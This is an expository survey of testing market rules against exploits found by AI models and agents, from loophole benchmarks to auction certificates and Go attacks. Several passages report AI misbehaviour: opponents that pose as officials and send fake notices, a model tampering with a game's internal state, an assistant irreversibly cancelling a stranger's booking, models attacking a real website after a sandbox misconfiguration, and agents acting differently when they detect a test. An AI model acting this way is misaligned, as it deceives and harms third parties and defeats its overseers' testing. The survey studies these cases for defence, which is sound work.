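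A weak judge leaves experts with many broken strategies to reject. Suppose a search produces 1,000 strategies, of which 250 work. If the judge accepts 35 in 36 working strategies and 20 in 36 broken ones, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the known schemes, it passes about 243 working strategies and 417 broken ones. An expert then has to reject nearly two-thirds of what gets through. Each of the 36 known schemes took at least nine hours to write up and verify, and many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

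### SocioHack's 72 rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested loophole search on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 from real regulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

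A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes a plan in ordinary language. The researchers tell it to score highly and don't mention loopholes. When they asked outright for a loophole, the model often refused, but it almost never refused to pursue a high score.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the outcome by matching the plan to a fixed list of actions, working out their effects from written rules and adding up the points. The first model isn't given the list, so it can't just try combinations of actions. Training makes high-scoring plans more likely. After each successful exploit, the system writes a patch and adds it to the rules, and a plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Each rule system gets ten rounds of six plans.

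Liu and colleagues scored the search by recall and precision. Recall is the share of historical patches that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of the strategies found that matched a patch. Suppose regulators made ten amendments and a search finds 20 strategies. If 18 of the strategies exploit loopholes that six of the amendments closed, recall is 60% and precision is 90%. The table compares training with three other methods that had the same budget of 60 plans.

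| Search method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 separate attempts, no training | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with new patches | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |
| Training on reward | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |

Training did best on the real rules, but the untrained model had already found 54% of the patches in 60 separate attempts. Training had no clear lead on planted loopholes, and in the invented worlds it did worse than the untrained model's 60 attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations contain several interacting loopholes, so it helps to keep adapting after a patch closes the first.

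Broad plans can also inflate recall. A single plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its rule system. Precision can be too low, because a real but previously unknown loophole counts as a miss. About 13% of the trained model's distinct strategies for the real rules matched no patch. Some of these may be new loopholes and others nonsense, but only a language model rated their feasibility.

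### Remembered loopholes and simulator bugs

The loopholes in the real regulations had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents, so they may have been in the model's training data. In the simulation of US drug-patent rules, the model's discoveries followed the order of a 2003 law and a 2013 court ruling, then continued to reforms that Congress was still considering. A model trained on text about those debates could have produced the same list without foresight.

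The invented worlds are better evidence. Recall there was no lower than in the realistic versions, so the model evidently didn't need to recognise a real institution. But another language model had written these rule systems around ten familiar types of loophole, so they don't show that the method can find a new type. In the tax study, Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memorisation was limited, because a model that remembered a scheme could have repeated it to get the top grade.

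Liu and colleagues also checked the language model that did the judging, and in 93 of 100 cases it agreed with the human verdict on whether a strategy matched a patch. Separate annotators judged whether the simulator had turned plans into actions reasonably, and 90% of their 128 verdicts were favourable. These checks support the scores, but they don't show that a plan would work under the real regulation. If part of a plan depends on an action that isn't on the simulator's list, that part earns no points, and training steers the model towards other ideas.

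Some apparent exploits work by tampering with the simulator rather than by using the rules. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a game in which players clear waste so that apples can grow. When researchers asked a language model for exploits, it wrote code that changed the game's internal state, for instance by making apples appear at every step. Such changes multiplied the attacker's score by up to 59, but no real participant could make them. Some helped every player, so a tester who tracked only total welfare would have seen an improvement.

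### What happens as patches accumulate

In five of the rule systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, for a total of 12 to 65 per system. Many later plans used the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the latest patch. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on recall.

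The ladder of bids shows how a patch can fail to address the cause of an exploit. In the first-price benchmark, a bidder with a value of 1 earns 0.50 in equilibrium and 0.75 with a full ladder. Suppose the seller responds by limiting everyone to four bids. The bidder can still bid 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.50, then withdraw every bid above the lowest winning one. She pays 0.3125 on average and earns 0.6875, so she keeps three-quarters of the extra profit from the full ladder. The withdrawal penalty from the US spectrum auctions would remove all of the extra profit.

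A patch can also be too strict. In four of the five long runs, no plan in the last round passed the checks. The patches may have closed the loopholes, or they may have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. Recall and precision can't distinguish these cases. Fratrič and colleagues suggest judging a restriction by the welfare gained from blocking avoidance minus the welfare lost from blocking legitimate behaviour. A designer should test each patch on honest participants as well as on the exploit.

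### Opponents selected by profit

A search does not need a language-model judge when the payoff is exact. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four economic games against an opponent run by GPT-5.2. A program wrote variations of the opponent's instructions, played each against the target, kept the four most profitable and repeated this for five rounds. The table gives the range of average profits across the six targets.

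| Game | Most the two players can earn together | Opponent's profit before search | Opponent's profit after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting 100, with costs of 30 each | 40 | 20–22 | 39–65 |
| First-price auction, item worth 30 to each | 30 | 4–14 | 17–29 |
| Trade, worth 80 to the buyer and costing the seller 40 | 40 | 18–29 | 37–60 |
| Project costing 100, worth 70 to each | 40 | 15–21 | 30–70 |

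If the opponent earns more than the two players can earn together, the target must be losing money. In the splitting game, all six targets lost money on average, although they could have refused every offer and ended with zero. The opponents had learned to invent deadlines, pose as officials and misstate how the game calculated profits. In the auction, for example, some sent fake notices that only very low bids were valid.

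Wang and colleagues then showed each target its worst games, had it write a short list of lessons and added the list to its instructions. Targets that had lost between 2 and 25 on average in the splitting game now made average profits of between 2 and 9 against the same opponents. An even split would have given them 20. Results against opponents that had searched again are only preliminary. Most of the improved targets held up, but a minority needed more rounds of training.

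These tests provide more evidence about the participants than about the rules. The auction's payment rule worked as intended throughout, and the fake notices would not have affected a script that ignored messages. Still, a designer could respond by removing the message channel or making official notices impossible to imitate.

### Attacking the best mechanism

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared mechanisms and then attacked the one that performed best. In their simulated market, 18 language-model traders each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules, gradually adding 16 scripted cheats.

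Honest traders earned the most under mediation, in which two traders can let a neutral program carry out their exchange. They averaged 1,556 points each, compared with 1,352 when they could cut ties with cheats and 1,209 when they could only talk.

Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats with language models and tried six versions of their instructions. With the first version, honest traders earned 14% more than they had against the scripts. The sixth cut their earnings by 13%, to 1,350. Its attackers cited real trades, added unverifiable claims about other traders' motives, and posted many decoy offers.

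Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken" because honest traders still made a profit, which is a low bar. Under the strongest attack, mediation scored about the same as the runner-up did against scripted cheats. Nobody attacked the runner-up in the same way, so it's unclear which would score higher if both were attacked. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once, and one run ended 14% higher while another ended 13% lower, so chance could account for much of the difference. A fairer comparison would give the attackers the same search budget against each leading mechanism and repeat every run.

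### Turning candidates into repairs

A search gives the designer a list of specific strategies to check. She can replay each one under the real rules, remove any steps that don't affect the profit, and ask an expert whether a participant could carry out the rest. These checks work even if the model found the strategy in its training data or by luck, because they don't depend on where the idea came from. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence.

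The designer can also rerun each confirmed exploit as a test after every rule change, with small variations to catch patches that block only the original version. The four-bid limit would fail such a test because a shorter ladder still earns more than a single bid. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends continuing such attacks after a market of AI agents opens, using people and automated attackers, and having a way to halt trading while the operator repairs a serious flaw.

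## Simulating markets whose participants are AI agents

If a company will use an AI agent to bid in a market, a tester can run that agent under the new rules and record what it does. The test doesn't depend on how closely language models resemble people, because the agent is the actual participant.

But she needs the right program, and before launch she doesn't know which models users will choose, what private instructions, tools and memory they will give them, or how common each kind of agent will be. Developers also update models after a market opens, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers ran into several of these problems more than 20 years ago in a market built for programs.

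### Early buying in the supply-chain competition

In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, first held in 2003, six programs ran rival computer makers for 220 simulated days. They bought parts from eight suppliers, assembled PCs and sold them. Because the market was software, a simulation could use exactly the same rules.

Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, trace the trouble to the suppliers' pricing formula. A part cost half its base price when a supplier had no orders and close to the full price when its capacity was nearly booked, so parts were never cheaper than on the first day. A program called TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each part on the first day of its first qualifying game, and by the second seeding round most entrants were buying heavily at the start. They bought before knowing how many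 PCs customers would want, so they could all lose money when demand was low.

Estelle and colleagues countered this with their own program, Deep Maize, which asked each supplier for 85,000 of each part, about 170 days' output, within 30 days. No supplier could deliver that, but the rules made suppliers reserve the capacity while they waited for an answer, so programs later in the queue got no useful offers that day. The organisers had foreseen such requests, and programs that refused offers got lower priority afterwards, but this penalty mattered little because everyone was buying on the first day. Deep Maize finished second, and its blocking requests raised profits for the whole field by curbing the overbuying.

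For 2004 the organisers changed the pricing formula and introduced storage costs. The qualifying round was in effect a rehearsal with the real participants. Early buying was still very high, so the organisers raised storage costs fivefold for the remaining rounds. The first of these, a seeding round, was also mainly for testing. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that first-day orders ended up 14% higher than in 2003, excluding games with blocking.

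Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated the rule change only after the tournament. They ran 2,670 games over six months, using versions of Deep Maize that multiplied its usual first-day order by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. For each level of storage cost, they looked for combinations in which no program could gain much by switching to another multiplier. They added up the six programs' multipliers in each combination. A total of 3.0 commits about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game.

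| Annual storage cost | Forecast total | What happened when tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (tournament average) | 3.0 to 4.5, from simulation | Somewhat above 4.5, in the tournament |
| 320% | Below 2.0, by extending the trend | 2.7 to 3.3, in further simulations |

The simulations supported the organisers' belief that higher storage costs reduce early buying, but underestimated how much would remain. At 320%, the programs also almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) concluded in *Empirical Mechanism Design* that no reasonable setting was likely to have worked. If the organisers had run the same simulations before the season, they would have had good reason to look for a different remedy.

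They would still not have predicted what happened in the final, because the simulated programs could vary only the size of their first orders, and the winner, FreeAgent, used a new kind of blocking. It blocked its rivals' orders for the cheaper parts while buying processors, which make up about half the cost of a PC's parts, at first-day prices. Some rivals had a backup plan and placed large orders the next day. Deep Maize, which had pioneered blocking a year earlier, had no such plan and lost an average of $5.12 million a game.

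A tester with perfect copies of the 2003 entrants would also have missed this. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out that a tournament follows only one path through the possible combinations of strategies.

### The first offer in Magentic Marketplace

Language-model agents can now enter a market without anyone writing a trading strategy for them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. A purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and customers' agents are told to find the cheapest one that does.

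Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

It's less clear how much this harms customers. A companion test, on the order of search results, used three identical businesses. If their proposals were equally good too, taking the first did no harm, and the test doesn't show that agents would pass over a better offer later. Other results suggest they might. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable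 businesses and then accepted their early proposals.

A marketplace could remove the reward for speed, without knowing which models its users will run, by holding all proposals for a minute and then delivering them together in random order. Three equally good businesses would then each win a third of the sales on average, even if every agent took the first proposal it received. This would stop businesses from racing to respond, but customers could still miss the best offer because the agents would be no better at choosing.

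### Honest reports in matching markets

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents apply for jobs, high schools or nursery places, with five applicants and five places in each market. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. They knew everyone's preferences and could submit any ranking.

Two of the mechanisms had also been tested on people, with the same instructions. One was deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof. The other, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), reruns the procedure after removing applications that displaced someone else without winning the applicant a place. EADA can give applicants better places, but they can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

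| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Truthful reports, people | Truthful reports, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| EADA | No | About 70% | 87% |

The agents reported more truthfully than people under both mechanisms but, unlike people, they were less truthful under EADA than under the other mechanism. A designer who chose EADA because people report more truthfully under it would lose that reason once agents applied on their behalf.

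Strategy-proofness didn't reliably predict honesty either. Top trading cycles is a strategy-proof mechanism in which applicants in effect swap their priorities. GPT agents were generally more truthful under it than under EADA, but Gemini agents were generally less truthful. GPT agents also misreported more often when Hoshino and colleagues described the market as a job market, although the rules were identical.

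Some agents named mechanisms and the best strategies for them in their reasoning, although the instructions gave neither. Part of their honesty may therefore come from recognising a textbook mechanism. That would be an advantage in a market that uses deferred acceptance, but a designer with a new mechanism couldn't rely on it.

### One seller with nine identities

In *Agent Bazaar* by Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), 12 seller identities offer used cars to 12 buyers. One dishonest seller controls three, six or nine of those identities and advertises poor cars as better ones. Buyers see each identity's reputation score, based on its last ten votes. When an identity's score falls below 0.3, the seller retires it and opens a new one with a score of 0.8.

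The dishonest seller took less than 5% of revenue with three false identities. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on the buyers' model, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. The buyers were therefore fairly good at avoiding fraud, partly because they bought less. Telling Gemini 3 Flash buyers to check prices against the claimed quality and look for suspicious patterns cut the dishonest seller's share by about 30% when the seller had six false identities. A tester who doesn't know users' private instructions could therefore misestimate that share by a similar amount, even with the right model.

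In a second market, five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms chosen at random. Karten and colleagues ran this market three times with each model. Of the 15 firms per model, 13 went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash, 10 with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, including Sonnet, even though all the firms had instructions to keep prices above cost.

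Each setting was run only three times. All five firms also used the same model, so the results can't show what happens when firms running on Sonnet compete with firms running on Gemini, which is more likely in a real market.

### Which findings are likely to outlast the models

All these experiments used models older than the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 in *Who Should Know What?*. The differences between the models they tested give some idea of which findings might not hold for newer models.

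| Finding | Agreement among the models tested |
|---|---|
| Agents favour the first proposal | All models, but the size varies widely |
| Fake credentials and hidden commands divert payments | GPT-4o often fell for them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never |
| Deferred acceptance produces honest reports | Both models |
| Top trading cycles produces more honest reports than EADA | The two models disagree |
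| More false identities bring in more revenue | All three buyer models |
| Price competition bankrupts most firms | Two of three models, in the main setting |

Findings that differ across the models are unsafe to apply to a new model. Those that are consistent are better starting points, but models released around the same time may share a weakness that later training removes.

Some remedies rest on incentives that can be calculated. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers can back a claim about quality with a deposit, which they lose if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. Suppose a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, and one who passes off the bad product as good earns $8. With an $8 deposit, cheating is less profitable than honesty if buyers successfully challenge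 more than half of false claims.

Lei and colleagues found that such deposits reduced deception among GPT-4o agents, as they had in an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers. The calculation is the same whatever the seller's model, but the buyers' model may affect how often they challenge. Sellers could also choose not to offer a deposit, so the scheme works only if buyers are wary of sellers who don't.

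### Agents that leave the simulated interface

All these simulations limit agents to a list of actions, such as sending a message or submitting a ranking, but agents connected to real software can do whatever the software accepts.

In August 2026, an Australian man's AI assistant, built on the agent platform OpenClaw, found a way to reserve gym classes long before booking opened (TechSpot, *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class*, 2026). When he was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether it could move him to the top. The assistant discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's place. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person in first position, and couldn't reverse the cancellation. The assistant was running Claude Opus 4.6, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

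A simulation of this waiting list would probably let participants join, leave and move up when somebody ahead of them left. It would have shown that nobody could jump the queue, because the rules didn't allow it, but the actual software did. A tester could have found the flaw by connecting agents to a private copy of the booking system, or by checking which requests it accepted from each user. This single case shows that an ordinary errand can end this way, but not how often. The Australian cyber security agency ASD (2026) cited it as an example of an agent achieving what its user asked for in a way he hadn't approved.

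The test environment can also fail to contain the agents. In September 2026, Anthropic described incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The lesson for market tests is to block outside connections at the network level, because telling agents they have no internet access doesn't prevent them from connecting.

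### Agents that detect a test

Language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Suppose an agent uses a loophole in 5% of real sessions but in only 1% of sessions it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, just over a third of the real rate.

The opposite error can also occur if an agent takes risks in a simulation that it would avoid in a real market. Anthropic checked for this by editing the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A model's written statements about whether a situation is real may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

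A market tester can make the same kind of comparison by giving an agent two versions of an auction that differ only in how much they look like a test. One might use placeholder company names, and the other realistic names and transaction histories. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, she shouldn't rely on the one that looks more like a test. Matching behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

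### When to renew the evidence

Updating the AI agents makes only some of the earlier evidence out of date. A proof that honest bidding is best whatever the others do remains valid, but a certificate that bounds regret against particular opponents does not, because the new version may play differently. A search that found no exploits also has to be repeated, since the new version may find loopholes that the old one missed.

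| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model or version enters | Prices, honesty, resistance to fraud and the search for exploits |
| Agents gain tools or longer memory | The list of possible actions, then behaviour over repeated rounds |
| One model's share of the market grows | Market outcomes with the new mix, including coordination on prices |
| The rules or the market's software change | All of the above, plus any proofs and certificates |

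If the operator controls access, it can run these tests before admitting a new version. Otherwise, it should start testing as soon as the version appears and limit how much the new agents can trade until it has the results.

The operator can't test every mix of models. Twelve agents, each running on one of four models, can form 455 mixes, and a fifth model raises the number to 1,820. It makes more sense to test mixes close to the one in the market, along with a few extremes, such as every agent running on the newest model.

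A trial with a few real users and low spending limits would include the private instructions and tools that a tester can't guess. The operator should record its forecast before the trial, so that the results can show where the simulation was wrong. After launch, it should keep comparing the agents' behaviour with the test results and investigate any difference too large to be chance, even if nobody has announced an update, because users can change an agent's instructions overnight while its model name stays the same.

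## Participants who search better than the tester

An operator who repeats a loophole search after every update can still miss an exploit that a participant finds later. The gain from the best exploit found is only a lower bound on what participants can gain, and if the search finds nothing, that bound is zero. Someone who enters the market later may search for longer, in a different way or with a better model, so a test that finds no exploit sets no upper limit on what that participant can gain.

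Both premises are hard to dispute. It is less clear how much a clean test is still worth and what else could set the limit.

### What 300 failed searches show

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent searches and none of them finds an exploit. If each search had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per search is below about 1%. But if that chance is 1%, a participant who runs 500 such searches has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of finding an exploit.

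The true rate may be far lower than 1%, or zero, but 300 failures can't show that. To be 95% confident that there is at most a 5% chance that any of a participant's 500 searches succeeds, the tester would need about 29,200 failures, or 58 for every search the participant will make. If 20 participants run 500 searches each, she would need about 584,000.

Even this assumes that the searches are independent. Searches that use the same model and similar instructions tend to fail in the same way. If her 300 searches provided only as much information as five independent ones, the upper limit on the success rate would be 45% instead of 1%.

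The calculation doesn't cover participants whose programs search differently from the tester's. Suppose an exploit takes six coordinated bids and the tester's program never plans more than four. The program will never find the exploit, however many times she runs it, so she learns nothing from those runs about a participant whose program plans six.

### From a lower limit to a certificate

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every strategy in the modelled game, including those the tester doesn't find. In the two-bidder first-price benchmark, if both bidders bid 80% of their value, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.64 and earns 0.128 on average. A tester who tries bids of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 finds that 0.3 and 0.5 each earn 0.1875 on average, so this bidder's regret is at least 0.0595.

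To get an upper limit on regret, the tester needs the expected-profit formula from the 80% menu example. This bidder's expected profit peaks at 0.2, with a bid of 0.4, so the regret is at most 0.072, however clever the bidder is.

Few auctions have such a simple formula. Researchers have tried both approaches on learned auctions, in which a neural network determines from the bids who wins each item and what everyone pays. The best-known design, RegretNet, is trained to raise revenue while keeping the estimated regret of honest bidders low. A program estimates regret by starting from random false bids and adjusting them in small steps that increase the bidder's profit, so the estimate is only a lower limit on the true regret.

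*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the published tests with a stronger search. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

| Learned auction | Revenue if bidders are honest | Regret, original search | Regret, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
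| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer seemed to raise the most revenue with little regret, which is the amount bidders could gain by bidding dishonestly, but its true regret was at least 70 times the original estimate. Its revenue figure assumes that bidders are honest, but they have good reason not to be.

The search method also mattered more than the search time. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, estimated regret was 0.00015 with a three-hour search and 0.0052 with a 217-hour search. A search by You et al. reached the same 0.0052 in just over an hour by first finding the most profitable false bid for each item separately, then starting from those bids.

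In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), Curry, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the search with a solver that finds the most profitable false bid and proves that no other bid does better. The solver can do this because they built their networks from units that output either zero or a straight-line function of their inputs, so linear constraints and yes-or-no variables can describe the whole network exactly. On average, the usual search had found only about 60–80% of the true regret. In one auction with two bidders and two items, it found 0.006 when the true regret was 0.011.

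To make the proof possible, Curry and colleagues had to replace the parts of RegretNet that the solver couldn't represent exactly. With two bidders, certifying a single set of values took a few seconds on average for two items but 161 seconds for three. Each certificate covers only one set of true values and one bidder who misreports. Most of the 1,000 random sets they checked for each auction had low regret, but a few reached about 0.1, and regret could be higher for sets outside the sample.

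When an auction sells a single item, a solver can check all possible bidder values at once. Such an auction can be strategy-proof only if raising a winning bid never makes it lose. If that holds, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, honest bidding is always best. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) used a solver to search for any case in which raising a winning bid makes it lose. When it found one, they could train the network further on that case, start again with a new network, or raise the winner's price to a level above which that bidder always wins.

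The resulting auctions were exactly strategy-proof and cost little revenue. With two bidders, they raised on average 0.26% less than a limit no strategy-proof auction can beat, compared with 4.2% less for a second-price auction with the best reserve price. But the solver can only handle tiny networks. For larger ones, *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) gives an upper limit on the worst regret that holds with high probability rather than certainty.

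### Games with no small certificate

An auction with many rounds may have an enormous number of possible histories. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) defines a certificate that doesn't require exploring them all. It consists of the explored part of the game, limits on what each player could earn in the rest, and a strategy for each player. The strategies are close to an equilibrium of the full game if no player could gain much by switching strategies, even if the unexplored parts turn out as well as possible for that player.

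Some games have small certificates of this kind. In two-player zero-sum games without chance or hidden information, a certificate may need to include only about the square root of the total number of histories. For a game with a trillion histories, that is about a million.

Other games have no small certificate. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. Zhang and Sandholm consider a version with many rounds in which only one player sees the other's past choices. They prove that a certificate with a small margin of error must contain nearly the whole game. Players have to keep randomising to avoid becoming predictable, so almost any unexplored branch could matter.

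Yet one strategy can be proved safe very briefly. A player who tosses a fair coin every round wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. The theorem rules out small certificates that a program builds by exploring the game, but not short arguments based on the game's structure. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding is of this second kind and covers infinitely many bids in a few sentences. A designer who can choose the rules has good reason to choose ones that allow such an argument.

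### Measuring what a search misses

Without a certificate, a tester can still find out how much her search tends to miss. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) does this for takeover auctions in which two bidders compete for a company whose value neither knows. Each bidder receives one or more noisy estimates of the value and submits a sealed bid, and the winner pays their own bid. The study scores bidders by the difference between their profits. It measures exploitability, the average of what each bidder could gain by switching to a best response.

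Naboulsi could calculate exploitability exactly in small versions of the auction. Naboulsi created strategies with known weaknesses by mixing equilibrium play with random bidding, then trained a program to exploit them.

| Estimates per bidder | Exact exploitability | Exploitability the program found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
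| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Naboulsi considers the program reliable down to about 0.04 with one estimate per bidder and about 0.10 with three. The study then gave each bidder eight estimates, which produces about 610 trillion possible histories, far too many for an exact calculation. The program found exploitability of 0.999 in random bidding and 0.071 in a bidder that ignored the risk that it would win because its estimates were too optimistic. It found none in two sets of strategies that other learning programs had developed for this auction.

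A search that finds zero exploitability is stronger evidence if the search has a known record than if it is untested. Naboulsi takes a zero to mean that exploitability is below about 0.04, which seems optimistic because the reliable range had already narrowed to 0.10 and above with three estimates. A trained strategy's mistakes may also be harder to find than random bids mixed into an equilibrium. Naboulsi calls the result a lower bound and does not claim that it is a certificate.

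### Go programs that lose to weak players

By 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It had trained by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, and many professionals and amateurs had used it since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that KataGo's training took. The attacking program won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs.

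The adversarial program won by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even with its search increased to 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Although finding the weakness took a large search, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

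KataGo's developer then added ring-shaped positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attack using 8% as much computing as the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It then lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but a new attack trained with less than 5% as much computing beat it in 81% of games. That attack's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined eight times as many positions, so the defence had made some attacks harder.

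KataGo's attackers could rehearse as often as they liked against a target that stayed the same, as bidders can once a seller publishes its rules. The comparison is imperfect, because KataGo is a player rather than a mechanism and the attacks didn't exploit a loophole in the rules of Go. A short set of auction rules also probably has fewer hidden weaknesses than a large neural network. Still, the case is a reason not to treat years of successful use as proof that no easy attack exists.

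### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

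For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. That version was a practice target, and the versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, because restoring the security of those versions would have meant doubling their key sizes, making HAWK uncompetitive.

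The original estimate of HAWK's strength was the amount of computation required by the best known attack, so it had the same weakness as a loophole search that finds nothing. According to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the model beat this estimate without new mathematics, by applying well-known tools much more thoroughly. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. A tester who had run only the copy that rejected the idea would have recorded a failed search.

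Long review still has some value. Anthropic also used the model to attack AES, a cipher that experts have studied since before its adoption in 2001. The model found a faster attack on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but the attack was still impractical and didn't break the full cipher.

### Whether defenders can search first

HAWK is also a success for the defenders, because Anthropic told its designers about the attack in June, before anyone had put the scheme into use. A market operator can likewise run the best available model on its rules before launch. The operator has some advantages over a participant, since it can test the real software in private and close a loophole for everyone by changing one rule. Checking a discovery by replaying it also often takes little effort.

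However, the operator has to find every serious exploit, while a participant needs only one. If the rules contain five exploits and the operator has an 80% chance of finding each independently, it will find all five only about a third of the time. Participants also have more time to search, and they will have models that didn't exist when the operator ran its tests. A search before launch is worth doing because it removes the exploits that are easiest to find, but the nine rounds in Go suggest that an operator shouldn't expect to run out of exploits.

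### Rules that need no forecast of skill

A strategy-proof mechanism avoids much of this race. The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction doesn't depend on how intelligent the bidders are, so it still holds when the bidders are better models. Strategy-proof mechanisms also protect participants who can't strategize well from those who can. Curry and colleagues point out that only some Boston parents knew how to game the old school-choice rules, and that the city adopted a strategy-proof system to be fairer.

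Strategy-proof rules are becoming available for more kinds of auction. *GemNet* (2024) describes a method for learning exactly strategy-proof auctions with several bidders and several items. Each bidder chooses from a menu of items and prices that their own bid can't alter, and the method adjusts the menus so that no two bidders choose the same item. It doesn't yet cover bidders who value some items more together than separately, the most important case in many spectrum sales.

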